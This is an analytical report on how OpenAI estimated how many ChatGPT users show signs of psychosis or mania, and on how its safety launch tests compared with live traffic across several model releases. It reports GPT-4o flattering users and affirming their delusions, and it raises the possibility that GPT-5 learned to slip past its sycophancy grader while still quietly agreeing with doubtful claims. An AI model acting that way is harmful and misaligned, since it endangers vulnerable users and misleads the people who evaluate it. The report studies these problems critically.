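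If instead 0.06% of users would show signs anyway and ChatGPT brings on the remaining 0.01%, the published figure would be the same, but ChatGPT would be causing the signs in about 80,000 people every week. This could be true even if the published rate were well below the rate in the general population, because many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison. OpenAI could randomly assign some users to a model that agrees less readily and, several weeks later, count how many people in each group show signs of delusion. The delay would matter because, according to Au Yeung and colleagues, users in most reported cases move only gradually from everyday use to unusual beliefs that the chatbot affirms and amplifies.

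Past model changes could provide weaker evidence. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was probably in use too briefly for much of this gradual drift to occur. The release of GPT-5 in August was a more lasting change, and a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* describes the new default model as less validating. A fall in the weekly rate of delusional signs over the following weeks would be some evidence that the older model's agreeableness had contributed to them, although publicity about chatbot delusions or a change in who was using ChatGPT could also have moved the rate. Outsiders cannot do this analysis without figures from before October.

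### Reactions and the request for a trend

Several experts who responded to the estimates thought the small percentages represented a large problem. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, told the BBC that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "can be quite a few people". OpenAI agreed that the number was meaningful and said it was taking the matter seriously. Robin Feldman, a law professor, credited the company for sharing the statistics but doubted that a person at risk could heed on-screen warnings.

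The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had seen a sharp rise in cases of delusions reinforced by chatbots and called for more research and clear guidelines. OpenAI's estimate covers a single week, so it can't be used to check whether cases rose.

Mental health professionals interviewed by the New York Times suggested that OpenAI might be understating the risk, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. Altman had written of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The professionals said that the most vulnerable people included those prone to delusional thinking, who studies have suggested could make up 5 to 15% of the population. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's 0.07%, even though 5% is about 70 times as high, because most people who are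 prone to delusions will not have an emergency in any given week, or mention it to ChatGPT if they do.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the most specific request in a New York Times essay published the day after the estimates. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler wanted evidence that the issues had been mitigated. He called the estimates a "great first step", as Tangermann reports, but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". In a syndicated version of the essay, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he proposes regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already issue on other safety matters.

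Raicu writes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Adler had earlier argued that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A fixed schedule would reduce this problem, because a company could not publish only after a good quarter. Deepfake Watch went further and said that without historical figures, the statistics were "little more than corporate theater". That seems too harsh, because even a single uncertain estimate gave the public its first idea of how many users were affected, and releasing it brought OpenAI a good deal of unfavourable coverage.

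OpenAI says that its measurement tools evolve, so future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones, though they remain useful for tracking its direction. A broader taxonomy, for example, could by itself double the measured rate. OpenAI could run the old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations and publish both results, so that readers could see how much of any change came from the method.

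To determine whether OpenAI had mitigated the problem, readers would need the failure rate as well as a consistent series of exposure rates. OpenAI published estimates of how much bad replies had fallen since August, but not the underlying rates.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months or a year. A year later, the company does not appear to have published a second prevalence estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, describes new safety features, tests with simulated conversations and pending lawsuits, but gives no new rate. It reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the rate were still 0.07%, as in October, at least 630,000 of them would be showing signs of psychosis or mania, but nobody outside the company knows whether the rate had changed.

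In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues still used the October 2025 figures to describe the possible scale of the problem, but cautioned that OpenAI had reported them itself and nobody outside the company had validated them. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. The figures that The Korea Times reported from it in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover time spent and responses to break reminders, not signs of distress. Digital Trends' account of the new test results that OpenAI released the same month also gives no new prevalence figure.

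OpenAI does publish aggregated data on how people use its products, updated quarterly, through a programme called OpenAI Signals. The data is meant to give policymakers a consistent reference point on the use of AI in the economy.

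## How classifier flags become a prevalence estimate

OpenAI has not published the method behind its October 2025 estimates. The closest documented example is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study its researchers carried out with the MIT Media Lab earlier that year. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, not delusions, but estimating the prevalence of psychosis or mania takes much the same steps. The developer decides which traffic to count, samples it, labels it, combines the labels for each user and week, corrects for the classifier's errors and calculates an interval.

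### Choosing and sampling the traffic

Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and their main analysis covered only Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak to ChatGPT. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of their classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones, so a rate measured on voice users would be far too high for ChatGPT as a whole. Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to use voice. In a separate trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues.

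The study also followed "power users", people who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Every classifier flagged their conversations more often than those of randomly chosen voice users. This makes the group useful for finding rare behaviour but unsuitable for estimating how common it is overall.

To estimate the share of weekly users who send delusional messages, a developer should sample users and label everything each of them wrote that week. If it instead labels a random tenth of all messages, it has a 10% chance of finding a user who sent one delusional message and about a 65% chance of finding a user who sent ten.

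Simple random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort when cases are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reduces this waste when estimating the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest makes items with higher risk scores from another model more likely to enter the sample, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item that was fifty times as likely to enter the sample counts for a fiftieth as much. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that every item has some chance of selection. A chatbot developer that sampled only conversations containing alarming words would break this condition, and weighting could not correct for the exclusion of conversations without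 those words.

### Labelling the text

Each of the 25 classifiers in the ChatGPT study is a question put to a language model, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support. Five of them check a whole conversation for broad themes like loneliness or dependence. The other 20 look for specific signs and run only if a related broad classifier flags the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, but the specific classifiers cannot recover a conversation that the broad ones miss. If the first stage catches 90% of relevant conversations and the second catches 90% of those it receives, together they catch 81%. A first stage that looked for distress might miss the woman with the porch light if she described her decoding cheerfully.

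Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, but they do not report how often the classifiers agreed with human labels. Their other evidence is indirect and comes from around 400 users who had also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged for seeking support or expressing affection, so the classifiers are probably detecting something real. But a classifier that raised twice as many flags as it should could produce the same pattern, so the survey is little help in estimating the true rate. The researchers present the results as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of individual conversations.

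In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, two of the authors and a Gemini model labelled the same 300 exchanges. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 between the model and one author, 0.59 between the model and the other, and 0.66 between the two authors. The model's most common mistake, which bears directly on sycophancy, was to label replies that corrected or agreed with the user as emotional validation. The study therefore treats its rates of correction and agreement as lower bounds.

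### Ambiguous text

Some messages are hard to label even for a careful human reader. The prompts in the ChatGPT study tell the language model to disregard the story when a user wants help writing fiction. In a delusion classifier, the same rule would avoid flagging a novelist who writes a paranoid narrator, but it would also miss a man who presents his own beliefs as a novel because he is afraid of being laughed at. Role-play is even harder to label, because a user can start a game in which the chatbot plays a trapped conscious being and a month later believe that the chatbot really is one, without any single message marking the change.

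Psychiatrists do not normally call a belief delusional if it is ordinary in the person's religion or culture. "God told me to forgive my brother" is an unsurprising thing to say in many churches, but "God told me to stop sleeping until the code is finished" might be a sign of mania. Suppose that 1% of users mention a message from God in a given week and the classifier wrongly flags one in 20 of them. Those errors alone would add 0.05% of users to the count, which is not far short of OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

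A daughter may paste messages from her father, who thinks the neighbours are poisoning his water, into a chatbot and ask what to do. A count of people in crisis should exclude her. But a developer looking for conversations where a bad reply could do harm has reason to include hers, since a chatbot that endorsed the father's theory could make things worse for both of them.

The classifiers in the ChatGPT study can also return "unsure". If a delusion classifier returned "yes" for 0.05% of users and "unsure" for another 0.04%, the result should be reported as a range from 0.05% to 0.09%. If the developer publishes only a single figure, readers can't tell from it whether the "unsure" users were counted.

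### From messages to users and from weeks to years

When Phang and colleagues labelled individual messages, they counted a conversation as flagged if at least one of its messages was flagged. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifiers on the same trial's conversations but reported the share of messages that were flagged.

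The any-message rule creates more false alarms in long conversations, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. They tried an adjustment that scores each conversation by how often a random subset of K messages would include a flagged one. If K is 10, a conversation with one flag in 40 messages scores 0.25 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed similar.

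The same problem arises when a developer counts users. Let f be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of innocent messages that the classifier flags. If errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a user who sends n innocent messages in a week is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ n × f

If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and each user sends 25 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about 0.025% of users each week. That is more than a third of OpenAI's published figure for psychosis or mania, 0.07% of users. The wrongly flagged messages are 0.001% of all messages, only a tenth of OpenAI's 0.01% figure for messages. A classifier may therefore be accurate enough to estimate the share of messages but not the share of users.

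Independent false alarms are close to the worst case, because false alarms that cluster affect fewer users. For example, the classifier might flag 40 messages from the same novelist.

If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends five messages a week has a 0.005% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 1%. Heavy users would therefore be common among those flagged even if they were no more likely than anyone else to be ill. They may be at higher risk, but we can't tell from the flags alone. Counting a user as flagged if any of their messages is flagged also catches more true cases. A classifier that recognises only half of delusional messages will find about 94% of users who send four of them, if its misses are independent.

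Adding up 52 weekly shares counts a person again each week the signs return. Counting each person only once creates a different problem, because false alarms tend to fall on new people each week while true cases recur. Suppose the weekly 0.07% consists of 0.025% false alarms and 0.045% true cases, and each person with real signs shows them in ten weeks of the year. If the same users were active all year, about 0.23% of them would be true cases, but the classifier would also have wrongly flagged about 1.3% at least once. True cases would make up about 64% of flagged users in any one week but only about 15% over the year. In reality, the denominator also changes, because more people use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in a typical week.

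### Correcting for false alarms and misses

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, also depends on how common the true cases are. Flags come from true cases that the classifier catches and non-cases that it gets wrong, so:

observed share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

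Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced for medical screening:

true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade text, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from human labels.

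A small difference in a classifier's specificity can more than double the estimated prevalence of a rare condition. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity catches 560 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,300 users. The observed share is then 0.156%, more than twice the true figure, and the precision is about 36%. If its specificity is 99.99%, it wrongly flags only about 100 users, so the observed share is 0.066% and the precision is about 85%.

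These values are illustrative, because OpenAI published none for its classifier. It also did not say whether 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users or already includes a correction. The table shows what the true prevalence would be under various assumptions if 0.07% is the raw share.

| Specificity | True prevalence if sensitivity is 50% | True prevalence if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.140% | 0.088% |
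| 99.99% | 0.120% | 0.075% |
| 99.95% | 0.040% | 0.025% |
| 99.93% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.90% | below zero | below zero |

At a specificity of 99.93%, false positives alone could produce an observed rate of 0.07%. It is hard to believe that a service with hundreds of millions of users has no true cases, and a prevalence below zero is impossible. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for these corrections, treats a negative estimate as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data. The zeros and negatives in the table are therefore mild evidence that OpenAI's pipeline, if it reported raw flags, had a specificity above 99.93%.

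OpenAI notes in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". It also estimates that one in 10,000 messages indicates psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would flag 80 messages per million correctly and 100 incorrectly.

When a sign is rare, false positives matter more than false negatives, as Dobi and colleagues also found in their analysis of labelling errors. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected share and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share. If the measured share were 0.07%, the correction would apply when specificity fell below about 99.993%.

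The correction can fail in several ways. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge for AI agents that handle transactions, includes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover those defects from zero flags. The study also describes its corrections for other batches as rough, because it measured sensitivity on patterns of defects but the observed share on individual turns. Correcting a weekly share of users with an error rate measured on messages would create the same mismatch of units.

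Error rates may also differ between groups of users. According to *Integrating the Rogan-Gladen into Epidemiologic Analyses*, the calculation must then use each group's own sensitivity and specificity. If a classifier catches 80% of cases in English and 40% in other languages, its average sensitivity falls from 60% to 53% when English speakers drop from half of users to a third. A developer that kept using 60% would report a fall in prevalence even if prevalence had not changed.

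### Validating the classifier

Human reviewers can measure specificity directly by counting the classifier's false positives among users they have confirmed to be non-cases, but this takes a very large sample. If they find no false positives among 10,000 users, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. False positives could then account for more than 40% of an observed rate of 0.07%. Lowering the bound to 0.007% would take about 43,000 users with no false positives, or more than a million messages at 25 per user.

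Reading a sample of flagged users is much cheaper, because it measures precision directly. The reviewers then need a separate sample of unflagged users to look for misses:

true prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of unflagged users who are true cases

In the example with a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier flags 0.156% of users. Reviewers who checked 1,000 flagged users would confirm about 360, for an estimated precision of 36%, give or take three percentage points. Confirmed cases are therefore about 0.056% of all users, give or take about 0.005 percentage points.

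Missed cases are harder to count. They make up 0.014% of users, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 7,000 unflagged users, on average, to find one. A random sample of 10,000 would contain none about a quarter of the time, and the true prevalence could then be anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.09%. Each miss found in the sample would add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, or 80,000 people out of 800 million.

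*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a much more common label. In its example, 13% of postings have the feature of interest and the labelling model misses 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings contains about 18 misses. Reviewers would have to check almost 130,000 users to find 18 misses in the ChatGPT example.

A developer can find missed cases more easily by reading more of the unflagged conversations that scored close to the cutoff, then weighting them to correct for the oversampling. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) spread its human checks in this way, though it was testing a grader of replies in simulated chats. Clinicians rated 375 exchanges, 31 to 47 from each of the automated grader's ten score levels, so they could find bad replies that the grader had scored as safe.

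Reviewers' errors also matter at these rates. If reviewers wrongly label one unflagged user in 1,000 as a case, a sample of 10,000 unflagged users will produce, on average, ten false cases and 1.4 real ones that the classifier missed. A second reviewer should therefore check every user labeled as a case. Pinterest validates its model's labels against the majority vote of three human labels. OpenAI has published figures for how often clinicians agree about replies, but not for how often they agree that a user shows signs of psychosis or mania.

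### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the share of all items that the classifier flags. It then adds the share flagged by humans minus the share flagged by the classifier in a smaller sample that both have labelled. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses this method to correct a classifier's labels on 17.7 million tweets with human labels on a random sample of 1,000 of them.

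A thousand labels can be enough to estimate the prevalence of a common category, but at a prevalence of 0.07%, a random thousand users would include fewer than one true case on average. To get a standard error of 0.007 percentage points, a tenth of the true prevalence, a developer using human labels alone would need to label about 143,000 users. Adding machine labels with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% would, in the basic version of the method, raise that number to about 233,000, because the false alarms add more noise than the classifier removes.

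*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that gives the machine labels less weight when they are noisy. It would cut the number of human labels needed to about 102,000, or to about 46,000 at a specificity of 99.99%. Concentrating the human labels on flagged users would reduce the number further. Even with these savings, the ratio of machine labels to human labels would be far below the 17,000 to 1 in the Twitter study.

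The same paper points out that a developer can reuse a Rogan–Gladen calibration for another model if the judge's error rates stay the same, while PPI++ needs human labels on each model's own replies. When the classifier looks for signs in users' messages, the calibration can go out of date even if ChatGPT doesn't change. For example, after a week of news about "AI psychosis", more users may joke about having it or ask what it is, and the classifier might flag some of those messages.

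### Attaching an interval

An interval based only on the number of sampled users can be far too narrow. In the example with an observed share of 0.156%, suppose the developer has labelled a million users and treats the sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. The corrected estimate is 0.070%, with a 95% interval of about 0.060% to 0.080%. But if the 99.9% specificity came from ten false positives among 10,000 non-cases, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected prevalence anywhere from zero to about 0.13%. Labelling another million users by machine would hardly narrow that range.

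*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review that uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, accounts for uncertainty in both the sample and the classifier's error rates. It recalculates the result 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random and new values of sensitivity and specificity from the range its human labels allow. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to draw whole users, because messages from the same person are not independent.

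If reviewers found no false positives in the validation sample, redrawing from it gives zero every time, so the interval would be calculated as if the classifier's specificity were perfect. The developer should instead use the upper bound on the false-positive rate from that sample.

### When the taxonomy changes

After a change of taxonomy, running the old and new versions on the same week of conversations does not make the earlier and later figures fully comparable. Suppose the old version counts 0.07% of users and a broader one, which includes isolated delusions, counts 0.14%. The next quarter, the new version gives 0.12%. Halving this would suggest a fall from 0.07% to 0.06% on the old basis, but the milder signs may have become less common while emergencies stayed the same or rose. To tell which happened, the developer would need to keep reporting emergencies separately.

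The measured share can also change while the written guide stays the same. If specificity falls from 99.99% to 99.98%, the observed share in the earlier example rises from 0.066% to 0.076%, an apparent increase of 15% with no change among users. An update to the language model that runs the classifier could easily cause a drop of that size. Phang and colleagues published their prompts but caution that the classifiers' performance depends on which model runs them.

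Pinterest treats sudden rises as suspect for this reason. It relabels the same items and has experts check the positives that most affect the estimate before accepting the change as real. A chatbot developer could also keep a fixed set of expert-labelled conversations and run the classifier on it every month. The set would have to include many ordinary conversations as well as difficult ones, because one extra false alarm per 10,000 harmless chats is too rare to show up in a few hundred hard cases.

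## Test results compared with live traffic at five OpenAI releases

OpenAI's fullest accounts of how a ChatGPT model did both in testing and with real users come from five releases between April 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI did not publish the live rate of sycophantic or otherwise bad replies for any of them, only percentage changes from an earlier model or the direction of a change. This is enough to check whether a launch test predicted the direction of the change, but not whether it predicted how often bad replies would occur.

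### GPT-4o, April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had done well on almost every formal check. OpenAI says its offline evaluations "generally looked good". In an A/B test, where some users get the new version while others keep the old one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process.

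The A/B test used live traffic, so its prompts were real. But it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns, all of which can improve when a chatbot flatters people. The update had also added thumbs ratings as a reward in training, so the test measured the model partly by a kind of feedback it had been trained to get. OpenAI thinks this added reward helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

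*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the decision from inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Employees called the winning candidate HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

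OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post, Willison (2025) said he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' "vibe checks". That is a fair criticism of this launch, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. If testers felt that half of all updates were slightly off, and most of those turned out fine, the feeling alone would rarely justify stopping a release.

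OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. By Sunday, real use had exposed a problem that weeks of preparation had missed. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Complaints are a poor way to detect delusion, however. In March, a month before HH, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. These emails weren't complaints, and users are more likely to press thumbs-up than thumbs-down when a chatbot has just confirmed their grand theory. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was at the time searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or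 psychological distress.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. It told users that GG had "more balanced behavior", but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Users had noticed a sudden jump in flattery, but GG was still sycophantic, though less so than HH. OpenAI had no sycophancy test or count from live traffic with which to measure the difference.

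OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches when proxy measurements or testers' judgement indicate behavioural problems, even if A/B test results look good.

### GPT-5, August 2025

By August, OpenAI could measure sycophancy both before and after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a fixed set of messages that resemble live traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI then graded a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paid users.

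This is the best match between a launch test and live traffic in the five releases. Both measurements cover the same behaviour and compare the new model with the most recent GPT-4o. A forecast based on the launch score would have been that about 36% of GPT-4o's sycophancy would remain. That would have been somewhat pessimistic, since 31% remained for free users and 25% for paid users in the trials.

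Even so, nobody can work out from these percentages how often GPT-5 flatters its users. If GPT-4o was sycophantic in 20% of live replies and GPT-5 in 6%, the fall is 70%. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.06%, the fall is also 70%. The launch scores fit either case equally well. More formally, suppose that

live rate = k × launch score

and that k is the same for both models. The live rate and the launch score will then fall by the same percentage whatever k is, because k cancels out:

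(k × 0.052) ÷ (k × 0.145) = 0.052 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 0.36

The close percentages are evidence that k stayed roughly constant between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but its size can't be calculated from them. OpenAI would have to publish at least one live rate to reveal k, and several more to show that it stays the same from one model to the next. It is also unclear whether 0.052 is a share of replies. In training, OpenAI scored replies by their level of sycophancy, and if the launch test used the same kind of score, 0.052 could be an average severity.

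The gap between free and paid users is another reason for caution. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so the gap may be noise. If it is real, the same model improved by different amounts for the two groups, and no single launch score could have predicted both amounts.

OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the model may have partly learned to avoid what the grader detects. For example, it could have dropped effusive praise, which is easy to detect, but kept quietly agreeing with doubtful claims. If similar graders scored the launch test and the live sample, both scores would then have fallen. A live trial is good evidence that an improvement carries over to new conversations, but it can't reveal a fault that the grader doesn't detect.

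General sycophancy fell sharply with GPT-5, but responses to users in crisis did not improve as much. OpenAI wrote in a later post that GPT-5 had reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by "more than 25%" compared with GPT-4o. The 15 August version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the cases in OpenAI's later mental-health test. These were hard cases, but the contrast fits the difference between flattering a user and confirming a delusion. GPT-5 might have stopped complimenting the sleepless woman on her eye for detail but still helped her decode the porch light.

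### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, this time to improve its replies to people in distress. It later published three measurements of the change, and the table shows how much bad replies fell on each. The launch-test percentages are calculated from the scores in brackets.

| Area | Launch test | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
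| Mental health | about 90% (not_unsafe 0.273 to 0.926) | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 95% (not_unsafe 0.507 to 0.976) | about 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | about 61% (compliance 77% to 91%) | 65% | 52% |

The columns don't all have the same baseline. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the launch tests and live figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The live figure for self-harm also includes the effect of safeguards that OpenAI added around the model.

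All nine figures show an improvement, so the launch tests correctly predicted the direction of the change, but they were much less accurate about its size. On mental health, the test implied that about 10% of the August model's failures would remain, but 35% remained in live traffic. On emotional reliance, the test implied that 5% would remain, but 20% did.

OpenAI had built those two tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly, so a new model had a lot of room to improve on them. OpenAI notes that it ran the tests retrospectively on the August model. In live traffic, some bad replies come in milder or less typical conversations, which the update may have affected less. Suppose half of the August model's live failures happened in conversations like those in the tests, and the update removed 90% of these failures but only 40% of the others. The overall reduction would be 65%,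 the published figure, without any error in either measurement.

The standard for live traffic may also be stricter. The live figures count replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior", while the launch tests count replies with disallowed content.

For self-harm, bad replies fell by 61% in the launch test and 65% in live traffic. This close match is weaker evidence of the test's accuracy than it appears, because only the live figure includes the effect of the added safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 30% of the bad replies the new model would otherwise have given, the model alone would account for a fall of only 50%, and the test would have overstated the model's improvement here as well.

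The self-harm result also depends on which OpenAI test is used. OpenAI's system card addendum includes two other self-harm sets, one on intent and one on requests for instructions, on which failures fell by 47% and 44%. About two weeks later, OpenAI published new scores for the same two models alongside GPT-5.1. The August and October models now tied at 0.893 on the intent set, while the reduction in failures on the instructions set grew to 60%. The larger improvements were more stable. In the new scores, failures fell by 93% on mental health and 96% on emotional reliance, even though the August model's failure rate on emotional reliance was now 31% instead of 49%.

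The clinicians' figures are the lowest in every row. The clinicians and OpenAI used different baselines, but OpenAI's numbers suggest that a common baseline would make the disagreement larger. If GPT-5 cut bad replies by at least 25% compared with GPT-4o, and the October update cut the remainder by 65%, then at most 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%, of GPT-4o's bad replies would be left. That is a fall of at least 74%, compared with the clinicians' 39%. The calculation assumes that OpenAI measured comparable replies both times and that the 15 August version was no worse than the one behind the 25% claim. The result makes it less likely that the figures differ because GPT-4o was much better than the August model.

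Chance probably doesn't explain the gap either. The clinicians rated 677 replies on mental health. If these were split evenly between the two models and half of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 95% interval for a 39% reduction would be roughly 26% to 50%. More likely, the clinicians used a different standard from the automated grader or saw a different mix of conversations. They also saw the largest improvement in self-harm, where the launch test showed the smallest.

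### GPT-5.1 and small differences between models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it again reported early A/B test results alongside its launch scores, this time for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. For the A/B tests, it gave only the direction of each change in live traffic and how confident it was. The launch scores use the not_unsafe metric, where higher is better, and each model is compared with its GPT-5 predecessor.

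| Model and area | Launch test | Early live trial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | worse (0.944 to 0.883) | slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | better (0.466 to 0.684) | slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | worse (0.986 to 0.945) | worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | worse (0.812 to 0.785) | better, high confidence |
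| GPT-5.1 Instant, self-harm | slightly better on both sets | no change, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, self-harm | about level on one set, worse on the other | better, low confidence |

On mental health and emotional reliance, the launch tests and live trials agree in two cases out of four. OpenAI had high confidence in only one live result, for GPT-5.1 Thinking on emotional reliance, and it went in the opposite direction from the launch test. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate in the launch test rose from 5.6% to 11.7%, while the live trial gave weak evidence of a slight improvement.

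Four cases are too few to establish anything, but a later OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern over a wider range of bad behaviour. Tests made of hard prompts predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time among categories whose rate in live traffic changed by at least half.

For the August and October releases, OpenAI had trained the new model specifically to improve on what the launch tests measured, and the tests correctly predicted the direction of change in live traffic. The changes with GPT-5.1 were smaller, and some were probably side effects of making the model more conversational. Side effects are the most important thing for a launch test to catch. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, was a side effect of updates meant to make the model more useful.

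### GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026

GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both kinds of launch test. OpenAI reports that the not_unsafe score on the fixed conversations fell from 0.923 to 0.895, so the failure rate rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. The score with simulated users fell from 0.920 to 0.911. The score for sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866. Graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour also got worse, though OpenAI says both changes had low statistical significance. The new model improved on emotional reliance.

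OpenAI also reviewed the model's safety in online experiments and "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate the differences between its offline evaluations and online testing.

The two findings may not conflict, because a small trial could easily miss an increase of that size. Suppose 3 in every 100,000 of the old model's replies are bad replies about self-harm (an invented rate), and the new model's rate is 36% higher, as on the fixed test. With a million replies from each model, OpenAI would expect about 30 bad replies from the old model and 41 from the new one. A standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 4.7 million replies from each model.

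OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial, so readers cannot tell whether "did not observe an increase" is strong evidence of safety or almost none. An upper limit on the increase, such as a statement that the data rule out a rise of more than 20%, would be far more useful.

Roughly 180,000 people, sending about 26 messages each, would generate 4.7 million replies in a week. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI could therefore have collected enough data within days of the launch, although grading it would have been expensive unless a classifier first picked out the relevant messages.

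OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of the promised investigation. The web version of the card, where OpenAI specifies that the scores are for the version shipped on 26 February, still contains the promise but no results. When it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, OpenAI repeated the promise in nearly the same words. It had again seen no increase in bad replies in live traffic, this time for mental health and emotional reliance as well as self-harm.

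The May card also has new scores for the older models, which widen the disparity. GPT-5.2 Instant failed 6.4% of the fixed self-harm cases and GPT-5.3 Instant failed 11.6%. With simulated users, the failure rates were 2.4% and 7.6%, a threefold difference, whereas the March scores had shown almost none. The older models or the test may have changed between the two cards, but the new scores made the question OpenAI had promised to investigate more pressing.

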